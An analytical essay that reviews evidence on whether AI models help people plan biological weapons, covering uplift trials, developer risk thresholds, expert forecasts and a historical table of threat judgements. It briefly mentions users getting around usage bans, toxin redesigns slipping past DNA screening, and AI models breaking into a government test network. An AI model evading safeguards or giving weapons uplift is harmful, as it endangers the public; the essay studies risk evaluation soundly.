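OpenAI's researchers tried to deal with both problems in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 got a research version that answered dangerous questions, while the students with GPT-4 got the ordinary version. Everyone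 did five written tasks about different stages of making a biological weapon, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

AI raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither gain was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI made many comparisons. Twenty tests of a useless treatment will produce about one false positive on average at the 5% level, so researchers often divide the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups. If it counted all 50 combinations, the threshold for each would have been 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

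OpenAI pointed out that strict corrections for multiple comparisons guard against false alarms, but in safety testing a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm. The objection is fair, but loosening the standard after seeing the results would make the results hard to trust. Choosing one main outcome in advance, as Active Site later did for its laboratory trial, avoids most of the problem.

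The experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students'. About 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts', but the experts also asked more detailed questions. Since no students had the research version, we can't tell how much of the gap in accuracy gains came from refusals and how much from the experts' knowledge.

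Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people should treat the two studies more as a guide to future research than as definitive findings. Los Alamos National Laboratory said it was going to work with OpenAI on laboratory tests because the earlier experiments had covered only written tasks. OpenAI had also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it expected. Since bioterrorism is still rare, it suspected that the main obstacles were things such as access to a laboratory and the skill to use one.

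### Novices who outscored experts

The models had improved much by 2025. In a study published in February 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of hard biology problems. Some were multiple-choice and others required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets.

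The study's main result, 4.16, is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of success rates. After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. That is roughly three and a half times as high, though novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

The estimate also depends on few people. Ten participants without a scientific background did six of the eight sets. The researchers had each person alternate between working with AI and without it, rather than assigning them at random. This has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but ten people may not be typical, and some participants had experience testing AI models. Another 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with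 or without AI.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI averaged 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The result shows that AI can make up for a lack of training on such questions, but it doesn't show that the novices had become as capable as virologists.

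The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test they scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. About half of the novices expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and the novices evidently rejected or garbled many correct answers. Such a study may therefore underestimate what someone would achieve by copying the model's answer.

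AI did not help on the one task where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. The internet group averaged 58% and the AI group 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of AI's benefit would have come from finding the right source, which participants no longer needed to do. Some refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions also affected this task, so the result is only suggestive.

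### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Developers run their own trials before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's tests of novices in 2025 contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, although uplift studies at the time often had only eight to ten participants.

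By 2026 Anthropic was also testing trained biologists. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which people with doctorates, but no experience of weapons or defence work, had 16 hours to write complete instructions for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each set of instructions for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

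| Who wrote the instructions | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six other biologists had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better. The size of the difference is less clear, because some accounts of the trial give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, while *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, puts the score without it at 0.27. The card's written results include none of these figures and describe performance in terms of critical failures, so the scores should carry little weight.

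The averages were also noisy. Biologists did worse with Opus 4.6 than an earlier group had with the older Opus 4.5. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but with ten people in each group the difference could easily be chance.

No one in either group wrote instructions that would have worked, although the average number of critical failures fell from 6.6 to 4.3. The best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best with Opus 4.6. The trial does not show that such biologists would always fail, because twelve failed attempts out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%.

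In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plans could work. No plan scored highly on both. Anthropic describes no comparison group, so the experts had to guess what the biologists would have written without AI.

### How scores become decisions

Anthropic's safety policy sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. The upper one concerns helping teams with expert members and moderate resources to develop new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

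Anthropic decides in advance which results would count as notable. In the trial of virology instructions, the cutoff was an average below 1.8 critical failures. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4. A median of 2 would count as meaningful evidence for the lower threshold, and ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts would count as evidence for the upper one. The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

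No formula combines these results, so the company has to use its judgement. It said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed the lower threshold, but applied the corresponding safeguards. This seems sensible, because missing safeguards could contribute to a disaster, which would be far worse than inconveniencing some researchers with unnecessary ones.

The upper threshold has been more contentious. Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. In June it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" and thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". An ordinary reader might think the threshold described that capability.

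Two months later, Anthropic changed the definition in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on new biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a model used to reach the threshold if it could "significantly help" such actors, but now it must "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model can therefore provide significant uplift and still fall below the threshold. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the new threshold.

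Raising a threshold just as models approach it looks bad, but Anthropic had announced in April that it would probably revise the wording. It argued then that the old definition, read literally, covered any model that made scientists more productive, and that it had always meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert. But the new definition overlooks teams that already employ good experts. They need no substitute for those experts, yet AI could still make them much faster. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised a similar objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepted substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worried that the company was now looking only at that one.

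A threshold also works only if the company applies the safeguards. The Next Web's article reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not cover 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026.

### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic released its latest pair of models on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model, but Fable has strong biological safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The company again decided that the model had not reached the upper threshold.

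*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the developer's latest trials with expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Most participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, meaning other experts thought the plans would probably fail.

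Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what score would have changed it. The question matters because a company that has not named such a score can explain away almost any result. Mowshowitz also doubted that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

OpenAI also has two biological thresholds, High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for each. The card rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High but not Critical for biological and chemical weapons, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio tested the model before its release on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes it as highly capable, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

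Some of OpenAI's newer tests involve no human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis; the test uses 21 results from seven academics. In another, the model carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. Such tests are quick to repeat and may reveal abilities that a novice would never draw out of the model, but they do not measure uplift.

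### Why plans and laboratory work gave different answers

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from AI, while Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit in their laboratory trial. Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so better models can't explain the difference. The results also conflict less than they seem to. Novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the written answers wrong, and people who do that badly on a written test are unlikely to do well in a laboratory.

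Part of the difference comes from scoring. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, but a single mistake can make a laboratory procedure fail. Suppose a procedure has ten independent steps, and AI raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 60%. If a grader gives one point per step, the average score rises from 5 to 6. The chance of getting all ten right rises sixfold, from about 0.1% to 0.6%. Even so, in a trial with 77 people in each group, the most likely result is that nobody in either group succeeds.

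Misplaced confidence can also do more harm in a laboratory, where a wrong answer can waste a week, than in a written test, where it loses a mark. When novices with AI told Zhang's team that they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, though, people find out from their experiments when they have gone wrong. Active Site's volunteers had eight weeks to try again, which may have let some of those without AI catch up.

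Anthropic warned in the Mythos Preview card that even perfect instructions would leave a significant gap between writing a procedure and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts. A higher written-test score with AI is therefore an early sign that AI could help in the laboratory, but a poor estimate of how many more people would succeed there.

### Whom should the tests represent?

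Developers can see what some of their real users do, as well as what recruited volunteers do in trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic called these users "working scientists", and several had links to state research programmes, so none fitted the picture of a lone amateur. All had got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries.

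Anthropic wrote of the scientists that "we do not assert that they intended harm", and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries. The same research could lead to medicines or vaccines. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence that a biological threat was imminent. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* omitted these qualifications and said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

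Even the scientists involved may not know that their work is intended for a weapon. Anthropic recalled that many researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat network had believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An uplift study avoids this problem because everyone knows the purpose of the task, but it also leaves out people who would refuse to work on a weapon if they knew, yet might contribute to one unknowingly.

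The scientists mostly wanted help any researcher might want. One drafted a whole grant application with Claude in about an hour. Another exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks while planning experiments and analysing data. Anthropic thought the second had gained little, mainly clerical help, because its safeguards had restricted the work to its weakest models. Anthropic had no baseline for this estimate, since nobody knows what the researcher would have done without Claude.

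These cases strengthen the argument for testing trained people. A trial with beginners shows little about how AI would affect scientists who already have a laboratory, colleagues and funding. AI might help them finish sooner or attempt something more ambitious. Anthropic's trials with biologists are closer to that situation, but spending 16 hours on an assigned task is very different from spending weeks on one's own project.

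The cases do not show that novices are a smaller danger. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones, and its investigators were looking partly for users linked to foreign states. Anthropic had also designed its biological filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. If the filters work, novices will rarely get far enough to become a case study, however many try.

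## What panels and forecasters said about AI and biological weapons

While developers ran their trials, others used the older method of asking experts about AI and biological weapons. A National Academies committee assessed what AI could design, and two surveys collected forecasts from specialists and superforecasters. In July 2026 a commission of former officials told policymakers what the uplift trials had found. We can now compare most of these judgements with later results.

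### Three design problems

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for the National Academies study that became *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, and the Defense Department paid for it. The report came out in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order.

The committee had to say whether AI tools trained on biological data could help someone design a germ that spreads between people and causes an epidemic. It did not consider general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which most uplift studies test, so its conclusions could hold even if chatbots made novices far more capable. The members saw no classified information, and like the 2018 committee they said their report was not a threat assessment. They also had little evidence, because most earlier studies of AI and biological risk, including those by RAND and OpenAI, had tested chatbots.

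Instead of giving one answer about "biological weapons", the committee distinguished three design problems:

| Problem | Verdict in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing a molecule, such as a toxin | Already possible, but any harm would probably be local |
| Making an existing germ more harmful | AI might predict a few specific traits, but poor data limited it |
| Designing a new virus | Beyond any available tool |

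The verdicts differ so much mainly because biologists have better data on the shapes of proteins than on the behaviour of viruses. AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out over decades. Biologists have millions of viral gene sequences, but they have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. A virus's behaviour also depends on its host and on many genes acting together, so it is much harder to predict than a protein's shape. Even with a perfect design, somebody would still have to make and test the virus. The committee thought AI models for biology did nothing to remove that obstacle, although automated laboratories might reduce it one day.

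The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy instead of trying to predict when AI would solve the harder problems. Under this strategy, the government decides in advance which developments should trigger a new assessment. For example, if someone builds a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, officials should assess the risk of people using the model to make a weapon. This strategy is much more useful than the Academies' vague 2020 advice to keep monitoring genetic weapons.

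### The verdict after six months

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, reported that they had used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the study in August 2026 (Pappas, *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*). The viruses worked in the laboratory and are harmless to people. The researchers had not trained their AI on viruses that infect plants or animals.

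Whether this result contradicts the committee's verdict depends on which version one reads. The Academies' press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), said that no AI tool for biology could design "a completely new virus". The report's summary said much the same, and added that no data suitable for training such a tool were known to exist. But the formal conclusion in the third chapter covers only agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential".

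The broad version of the claim now looks wrong. The AI-designed viruses can reproduce, and Scientific American reports that the models used to design them were trained on the genomes of more than two million viruses that infect bacteria. A defender of the claim could reply that the viruses were not completely new, since they are more than 90% similar to known ones and the designers used a real virus as a template. The committee distinguished between designing something from scratch and working from a single example. But the press release omits this distinction, and most readers would have concluded from it that AI could not do what the researchers did six months later.

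The narrow version still held in September 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that a laboratory had shown to work. The bacterial viruses are only weak evidence that this will happen soon, because the committee was doubtful mainly for lack of data on how human viruses behave, and the bacterial-virus study did not provide any.

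The committee also correctly warned that AI could redesign simple molecules such as toxins so that DNA suppliers' security checks might miss them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that some AI-redesigned toxic proteins got past the checks, and they quickly released software fixes.

The verdict on new viruses described the present, so strictly speaking it was not a failed forecast. But it gave no indication of how long it was likely to remain true, which an official would have wanted to know. The if-then advice handled this better, because the committee's list of developments to monitor included AI design of "fully replicating infectious agents". The September study was at least close to that, so it was a good reason to reassess the risk.

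One weakness of the advice is that the committee expected new datasets to give early warning of new abilities. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers do not know how training data translate into ability. A model might need data on a particular kind of virus, or it might extrapolate from data on viruses in general. If it can extrapolate, an official watching for a specific dataset might get no warning. Berke also said that researchers do not know how quickly full design ability would follow the first signs of it.

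### A threshold that AI had already reached

The committee gave no probabilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, collected some from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how their answer would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026.

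The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about solving practical problems in virus experiments. Some of the other 12 scenarios produced similar increases, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. Over a decade, a constant annual risk of 0.3% would amount to about 3%, and 1.5% to about 14%.

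These estimates are far below those in the earlier bioterrorism surveys, but the earlier questions did not require nearly as many deaths. These estimates are also almost impossible to score, since a year without such an epidemic would be about equally consistent with an estimate of 0.3% and one of 1.5%.

The respondents also predicted when AI would reach each ability, and those forecasts are much easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that most experts expected the abilities between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then tested this with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best of five teams by April 2025, only months after the survey, so the forecast was wrong by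 more than five years. AI had probably also reached a second listed ability, which involved long written answers about biological threats.

The experts' real estimate was not necessarily 1.5%. When they answered, they thought AI was unlikely to pass the test by early 2026, so they may have been imagining a world in which AI was advancing quickly at everything, including practical help. If so, a model that did well on this test but was less useful in a laboratory would be less dangerous than the AI they had in mind.

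The experts also seem to have put a lot of weight on the written test. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.5% if AI got a high score on the test and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the second scenario sounds far more dangerous than the first, and the forecasts do not reflect that.

The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if half of non-experts could make a virus. With two safeguards in place, their estimate fell to 0.4%. AI companies would have to protect their models against users who try to bypass their restrictions, and the law would have to require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In August 2026, many suppliers screened orders voluntarily, but American law did not require it.

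### Predicting the laboratory trial

The institute's second survey asked about an experiment that was already under way. Active Site contacted the institute in August 2025, during its laboratory trial with novices. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people what share of volunteers in each group would complete all three core tasks. The median forecasts were as follows:

| Who made the forecast | Number | Without AI | With AI |
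|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents, including 30 biosecurity experts | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| *Actual result* | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for people without AI may have been reasonable. If their true success rate was 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among the 76 people would be about 9%. The forecast for people with AI is much harder to defend. If their true success rate was 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would be less than one in 250.

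The trial's designers had also been too optimistic. According to Hong and colleagues, they calculated how many volunteers they needed by assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have been plenty if those assumptions had been right. The researchers mention other evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of interventions that social scientists test.

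The superforecasters' medians were closer than the specialists', but the evidence for a general difference is weak. Parry and colleagues made four statistical comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The one that came nearest compared virologists with everyone else on the AI group, where a gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of samples. They call this order robust, but that seems too strong because the order may have changed in nearly a quarter of the samples.

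The researchers also ranked respondents by their accuracy on 12 questions. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, a top 15 without virologists would occur only about 1.5% of the time. This hints that accuracy was related to profession, but the researchers admit that the cutoff of 15 was arbitrary, and one could make many other comparisons.

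The virologists' forecasts also look better when judged only on how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. Hong and colleagues' later statistical model estimated an increase of about a third for the core tasks, with an interval from a 31% decrease to a 135% increase. That range is too wide to show which group was right about AI's effect, but the virologists were clearly wrong about how well beginners would do without AI.

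### How the forecasters changed their minds

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. (This survey counted any outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, including one that began with a laboratory accident.)

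A small change was reasonable, since the trial tested only some of the skills an attack would need. But the respondents did think such trials were relevant. Their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

The second survey's results make the first survey's conditional forecast look doubtful. When the second group first answered, AI had already matched the virologists on the written test, yet the group's median was 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the first group had forecast for that case. The two groups were different people, and some in the second may not have known about the test result. But if experts had thought that the score made an epidemic five times as likely, the second survey should have shown some sign of it.

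The answers also became more alike after respondents saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus, but people can also converge by copying each other. The respondents now expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, surprisingly close agreement about a rapidly changing technology. The reanalysis of the DNA task later found that newer models no longer made the mistakes it examined, so 7% may be too low, and the forecasters may have overcorrected after overestimating AI the first time.

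### Too slow and too quick

Experts in the two surveys erred in opposite directions. They expected AI to take longer to do well on a written test than it did, and they expected it to give more practical help than it did. The surveys put different questions to mostly different people, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But both errors make sense if experts assumed that test scores and practical help would rise together.

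A test score depends mainly on the model, and models were improving faster than most biologists had noticed. Specialists also write the questions in such tests, while novices in a laboratory have to think of their own questions and then do the work by hand.

Part of the second error had nothing to do with AI. The virologists' forecast for the AI group was about 35 percentage points too high. About 23 of those points came from overestimating what beginners could do without AI, and about 11 from overestimating how much AI would help them. People who have done something for years often forget how hard it was to learn. The whole sample's forecast was about 22 points too high, and only about five of those points came from overestimating beginners without AI, so most of its error was about AI's effect.

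The two errors have different consequences. An official who believed the first survey's dates would have expected to have at least five years to prepare for a model that matched virologists, when one already existed, and would have acted too late. An official who believed the forecasts for the trial would have expected a chatbot to more than double the number of successful beginners, and might have spent money on the wrong problem, for instance by restricting novices' access to chatbots instead of monitoring people with laboratory training.

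### What the Commission told policymakers

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group that advises the American government, added AI to its list of technology priorities in July 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says, without citing a source, that controlled uplift trials have shown that people with "modest scientific backgrounds" produce "significantly stronger biological weapons acquisition plans" when they have a frontier model.

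The sentence has some support as a description of written plans. The closest match is probably the set of small trials that Anthropic ran with novices in 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. But the two prominent studies of 2024 found no statistically significant benefit. The model did significantly improve written instructions in Anthropic's later trial, but the participants had doctorates in biology, which is more than a modest background.

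The Commission also writes that "that gap closed across successive model generations in mere months". The only gap mentioned in the sentence is between people with AI and people without it. If that gap had closed, AI would no longer be helping, which is the opposite of the Commission's point. The Commission may have meant that the gap had widened, or that novices with AI were catching up with experts, but it gives no citation that would let readers check.

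The largest omission from the Commission's statement is the laboratory trial, which Hong and colleagues had published five months earlier. The statement defines uplift as an increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm, and a better plan increases that ability only if the person can carry it out. An accurate summary would have said that AI had improved some people's written plans, but that the one large laboratory trial had found no clear increase in the number of novices who completed the core tasks.

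The Commission did not need the stronger claim to argue for more investment in disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and better tests of AI models, all of which would be sensible even if the evidence on uplift remained mixed. It also asked for repeatable uplift trials with "meaningful baselines". That is good advice, but its endnote cites the paper that introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which compares AI models with virologists and does not measure how much AI helps people.

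## Which judgements held up, and why

The table below lists the main judgements and their outcomes. The second column shows which of the four questions each judgement addressed: nature, actor (who could build the weapon), intent or harm.

| Judgement | Question | Evidence | Checkable by | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most physicists, 1939: an atomic bomb is impractical | Nature, actor | Estimate that it needed tons of uranium | 1945 | First test in July 1945 | Complacent |
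| MAUD Committee, 1941: practicable, material ready by end of 1943 | Nature, actor | Experiments, calculations | End of 1943 | Same test | Right on feasibility, overblown on date |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1941: three or four years | Nature, actor | New measurements | Late 1945 | Same test | Right |
| Livermore, 1967: a small country could design a bomb | Actor (design only) | Design by three new PhDs | 1967 | Laboratory expected it to work; details still secret | Probably right |
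| Some Western scientists, 1980s: bad meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak | Actor, intent | Soviet account | 1992 | A military compound was the source | Complacent |
| BMA, 1999: ethnic weapons possible within ten years | Nature, actor | Trends in genetics | January 2009 | Still not shown to be feasible in 2020 | Overblown |
| JASON, 1999: no practical hafnium trigger within 20 years | Nature, actor | Nuclear theory, Collins's data | July 2019 | No trigger | Right |
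| Lugar's experts, 2005: 20% chance of a major biological attack | Actor, intent, harm | Opinion | Early 2015 | No attack | Not decidable from one outcome |
| Graham's commission, 2008: terrorist attack "more likely than not" | Actor, intent | Little shown | End of 2013 | No mass-casualty attack | Overblown |
| James Clapper, 2013: "remote chance" of a crippling cyberattack | Actor, intent, harm | Intelligence | March 2015 | No such attack | Right |
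| Internet experts, 2014: 61% expected "widespread harm" from a cyberattack | Actor, intent, harm | Opinion | 2025 | Costly attacks, no catastrophe | Overblown |
| 59 experts, 2015: 57.5% chance of a large biological attack | Actor, intent, harm | Opinion | 2025 | No attack | Overblown, on weak evidence |
| National Academies, March 2025: no AI tool can design a new virus | Actor | Review of tools and data | At once | AI-designed bacterial viruses six months later | Broad claim complacent, narrow claim held |
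| Experts on AI: no match for top virologists on a written test until after 2030 | Actor (indirectly) | Opinion | April 2025 | AI already matched them | Complacent |
| Forecasters, 2025: 27% of novices with AI finish the core laboratory tasks | Actor | Opinion | End of trial | 5.2% finished | Overblown |
| Same forecasters: 0.3% chance of a huge human-caused outbreak in 2028 | Actor, intent, harm | Opinion | End of 2028 | Not known | Not yet decidable |
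| AISI, 2026: its hardest test network would hold for longer | Actor | Not stated | December 2026 | Two AI models broke in | Complacent |

### From "possible" to "soon"

The BMA is the clearest example of a panel that moved from "possible in principle" to "coming soon". In 1997 Vivienne Nathanson said a weapon might follow if genetically targeted drugs could have harmful versions, which she called "likely to be the case", Disarmament Diplomacy reported. Each step in such an argument can sound likely even when the conclusion is unlikely. If a weapon needs four separate advances, and each has a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, the chance of getting all four is about 24% (0.7^4). The chance is higher if one advance makes the others easier, but someone who hears that each advance is likely will probably still overestimate it.

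The BMA was also vague about who would attack, as were most people who warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor. Graham's commission named terrorists, but it had little basis for saying that they were about to acquire the necessary skill. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, a paper that otherwise builds on the commission's work, conceded that the prediction was "arguably not substantiated in the text of the report".

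Other overblown judgements don't fit this pattern. The MAUD Committee knew which governments might build the bomb, but its forecast was still a year and a half too early. The people who predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial knew the participants, the tasks and the deadline, yet their median forecast for the AI group was five times the actual rate. Naming the actor doesn't prevent mistakes, though it makes them easier to find. Supporters of the hafnium programme made a more basic mistake by planning for a weapon before anyone had confirmed that it was physically possible.

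### What the complacent missed

The scientists who believed the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk lacked information that the Soviet state was hiding. Biologists were in a similar position in 1975, when they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the safety of new techniques for recombining DNA. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* recounts that one of the organisers, David Baltimore, remarked soon afterwards that a treaty against biological warfare would be a good idea. An American arms control official then called to tell him that one already existed. By then the Soviet Union had started a weapons programme that used the same techniques, but outsiders learned of it only much later. In 1980 the treaty's members formally agreed that the ban covered recombinant DNA, but their agreement did not reveal the programme.

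Secrecy can also make people too alarmed. Brito and Watkins (2012), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, compare warnings about cyberattacks with American fears of a "bomber gap" in the late 1950s and with the portrayal of Iraq before the 2003 invasion. In both cases officials overestimated the weapons a secretive government had. Analysts who cannot see inside a programme have to guess, and they tend to rely on what they already believe about that government. Secrecy therefore explains why Sverdlovsk was hard to judge, but not why so many scientists erred on the reassuring side. Distrust of the Reagan administration probably contributed to that error.

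The physicists of 1939 were missing a calculation, and most of the case against a bomb no longer held once Frisch and Peierls did it. A judgement that depends on one number is fragile, but it is easy to correct because critics know what to check.

The experts who expected AI to take until after 2030 to match top virologists on a written test underestimated how fast the models were improving, as AISI later did with its test network. Neither explanation fits their error, because nobody had hidden the models from them and no single calculation had misled them.

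### A test helps, and so does saying no

JASON proposed an experiment that could have proved it wrong. The National Academy's third review gave a range of dates, and Clapper gave a deadline and described the damage he had in mind. All three were right, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that testable judgements are more reliable, because only a testable judgement can be shown to be right. Graham's commission and the forecasters of the laboratory trial also made testable predictions, which turned out to be wrong.

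JASON and Clapper also had the advantage of predicting that nothing would happen. Most proposed weapons never appear and most years pass without a catastrophe, so anyone who always answered "no" would have done well on hafnium, ethnic weapons, bioterrorism and cyber catastrophe. The same person would have missed the atomic bomb and the Soviet biological programme, which mattered far more than all those successes. JASON differs from a habitual sceptic because it gave reasons that other physicists could check.

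### Who gains from a warning

Political scientists call exaggerated talk of danger "threat inflation". According to a chapter on American foreign policy from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, it need not involve lying. A speaker can describe a real possibility and leave out its probability, like someone who warns a beginner on a gentle ski slope in New Hampshire about avalanches in the Rockies. Leon Panetta did this in his speech on a "cyber Pearl Harbor", where he listed terrible possibilities and gave no odds.

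The chapter explains the habit mainly by who gains and who pays. A defence agency or contractor may gain a lot from a new programme, while each taxpayer loses very little and has no reason to spend months checking whether the threat is real. Checking is also hard, since few people outside government can observe a foreign missile or a terrorist cell. When a threat fades, the organisations that grew up around it remain and have to justify their budgets. Still, according to the chapter, prudent warnings can be hard to tell from inflated ones, especially when the speaker's job is to warn people.

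Brito and Watkins made a similar argument about cybersecurity and the companies that profit from it. A reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, argued that they were wrong to call the threat exaggerated. Both sides now have some support, since the catastrophe did not come but ordinary attacks proved very costly.

Money explains some of the overblown judgements better than others. The BMA's doctors had no weapons contracts to win, although they wanted a stronger treaty. Leitenberg wrote in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that the risk of bioterrorism had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade. The US Army War College published the work, so at least one military institution was willing to print the sceptical case. Deliberate exaggeration is also hard to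 prove, because people who have spent their careers on a danger may sincerely overestimate it. A book edited by Thrall and Cramer treats psychology as a separate explanation of threat inflation, alongside domestic politics, international rivalry, and the shared ideas that shape what a society fears.

Repetition can make a weak judgement look stronger. Leitenberg later described a series of reports and special commissions that stressed bioterrorism in the autumn of 2008, while the Washington Post quoted unnamed officials and experts on the danger of an attack around the election. These look like several independent confirmations, but the reports may have drawn on the same small circle of specialists.

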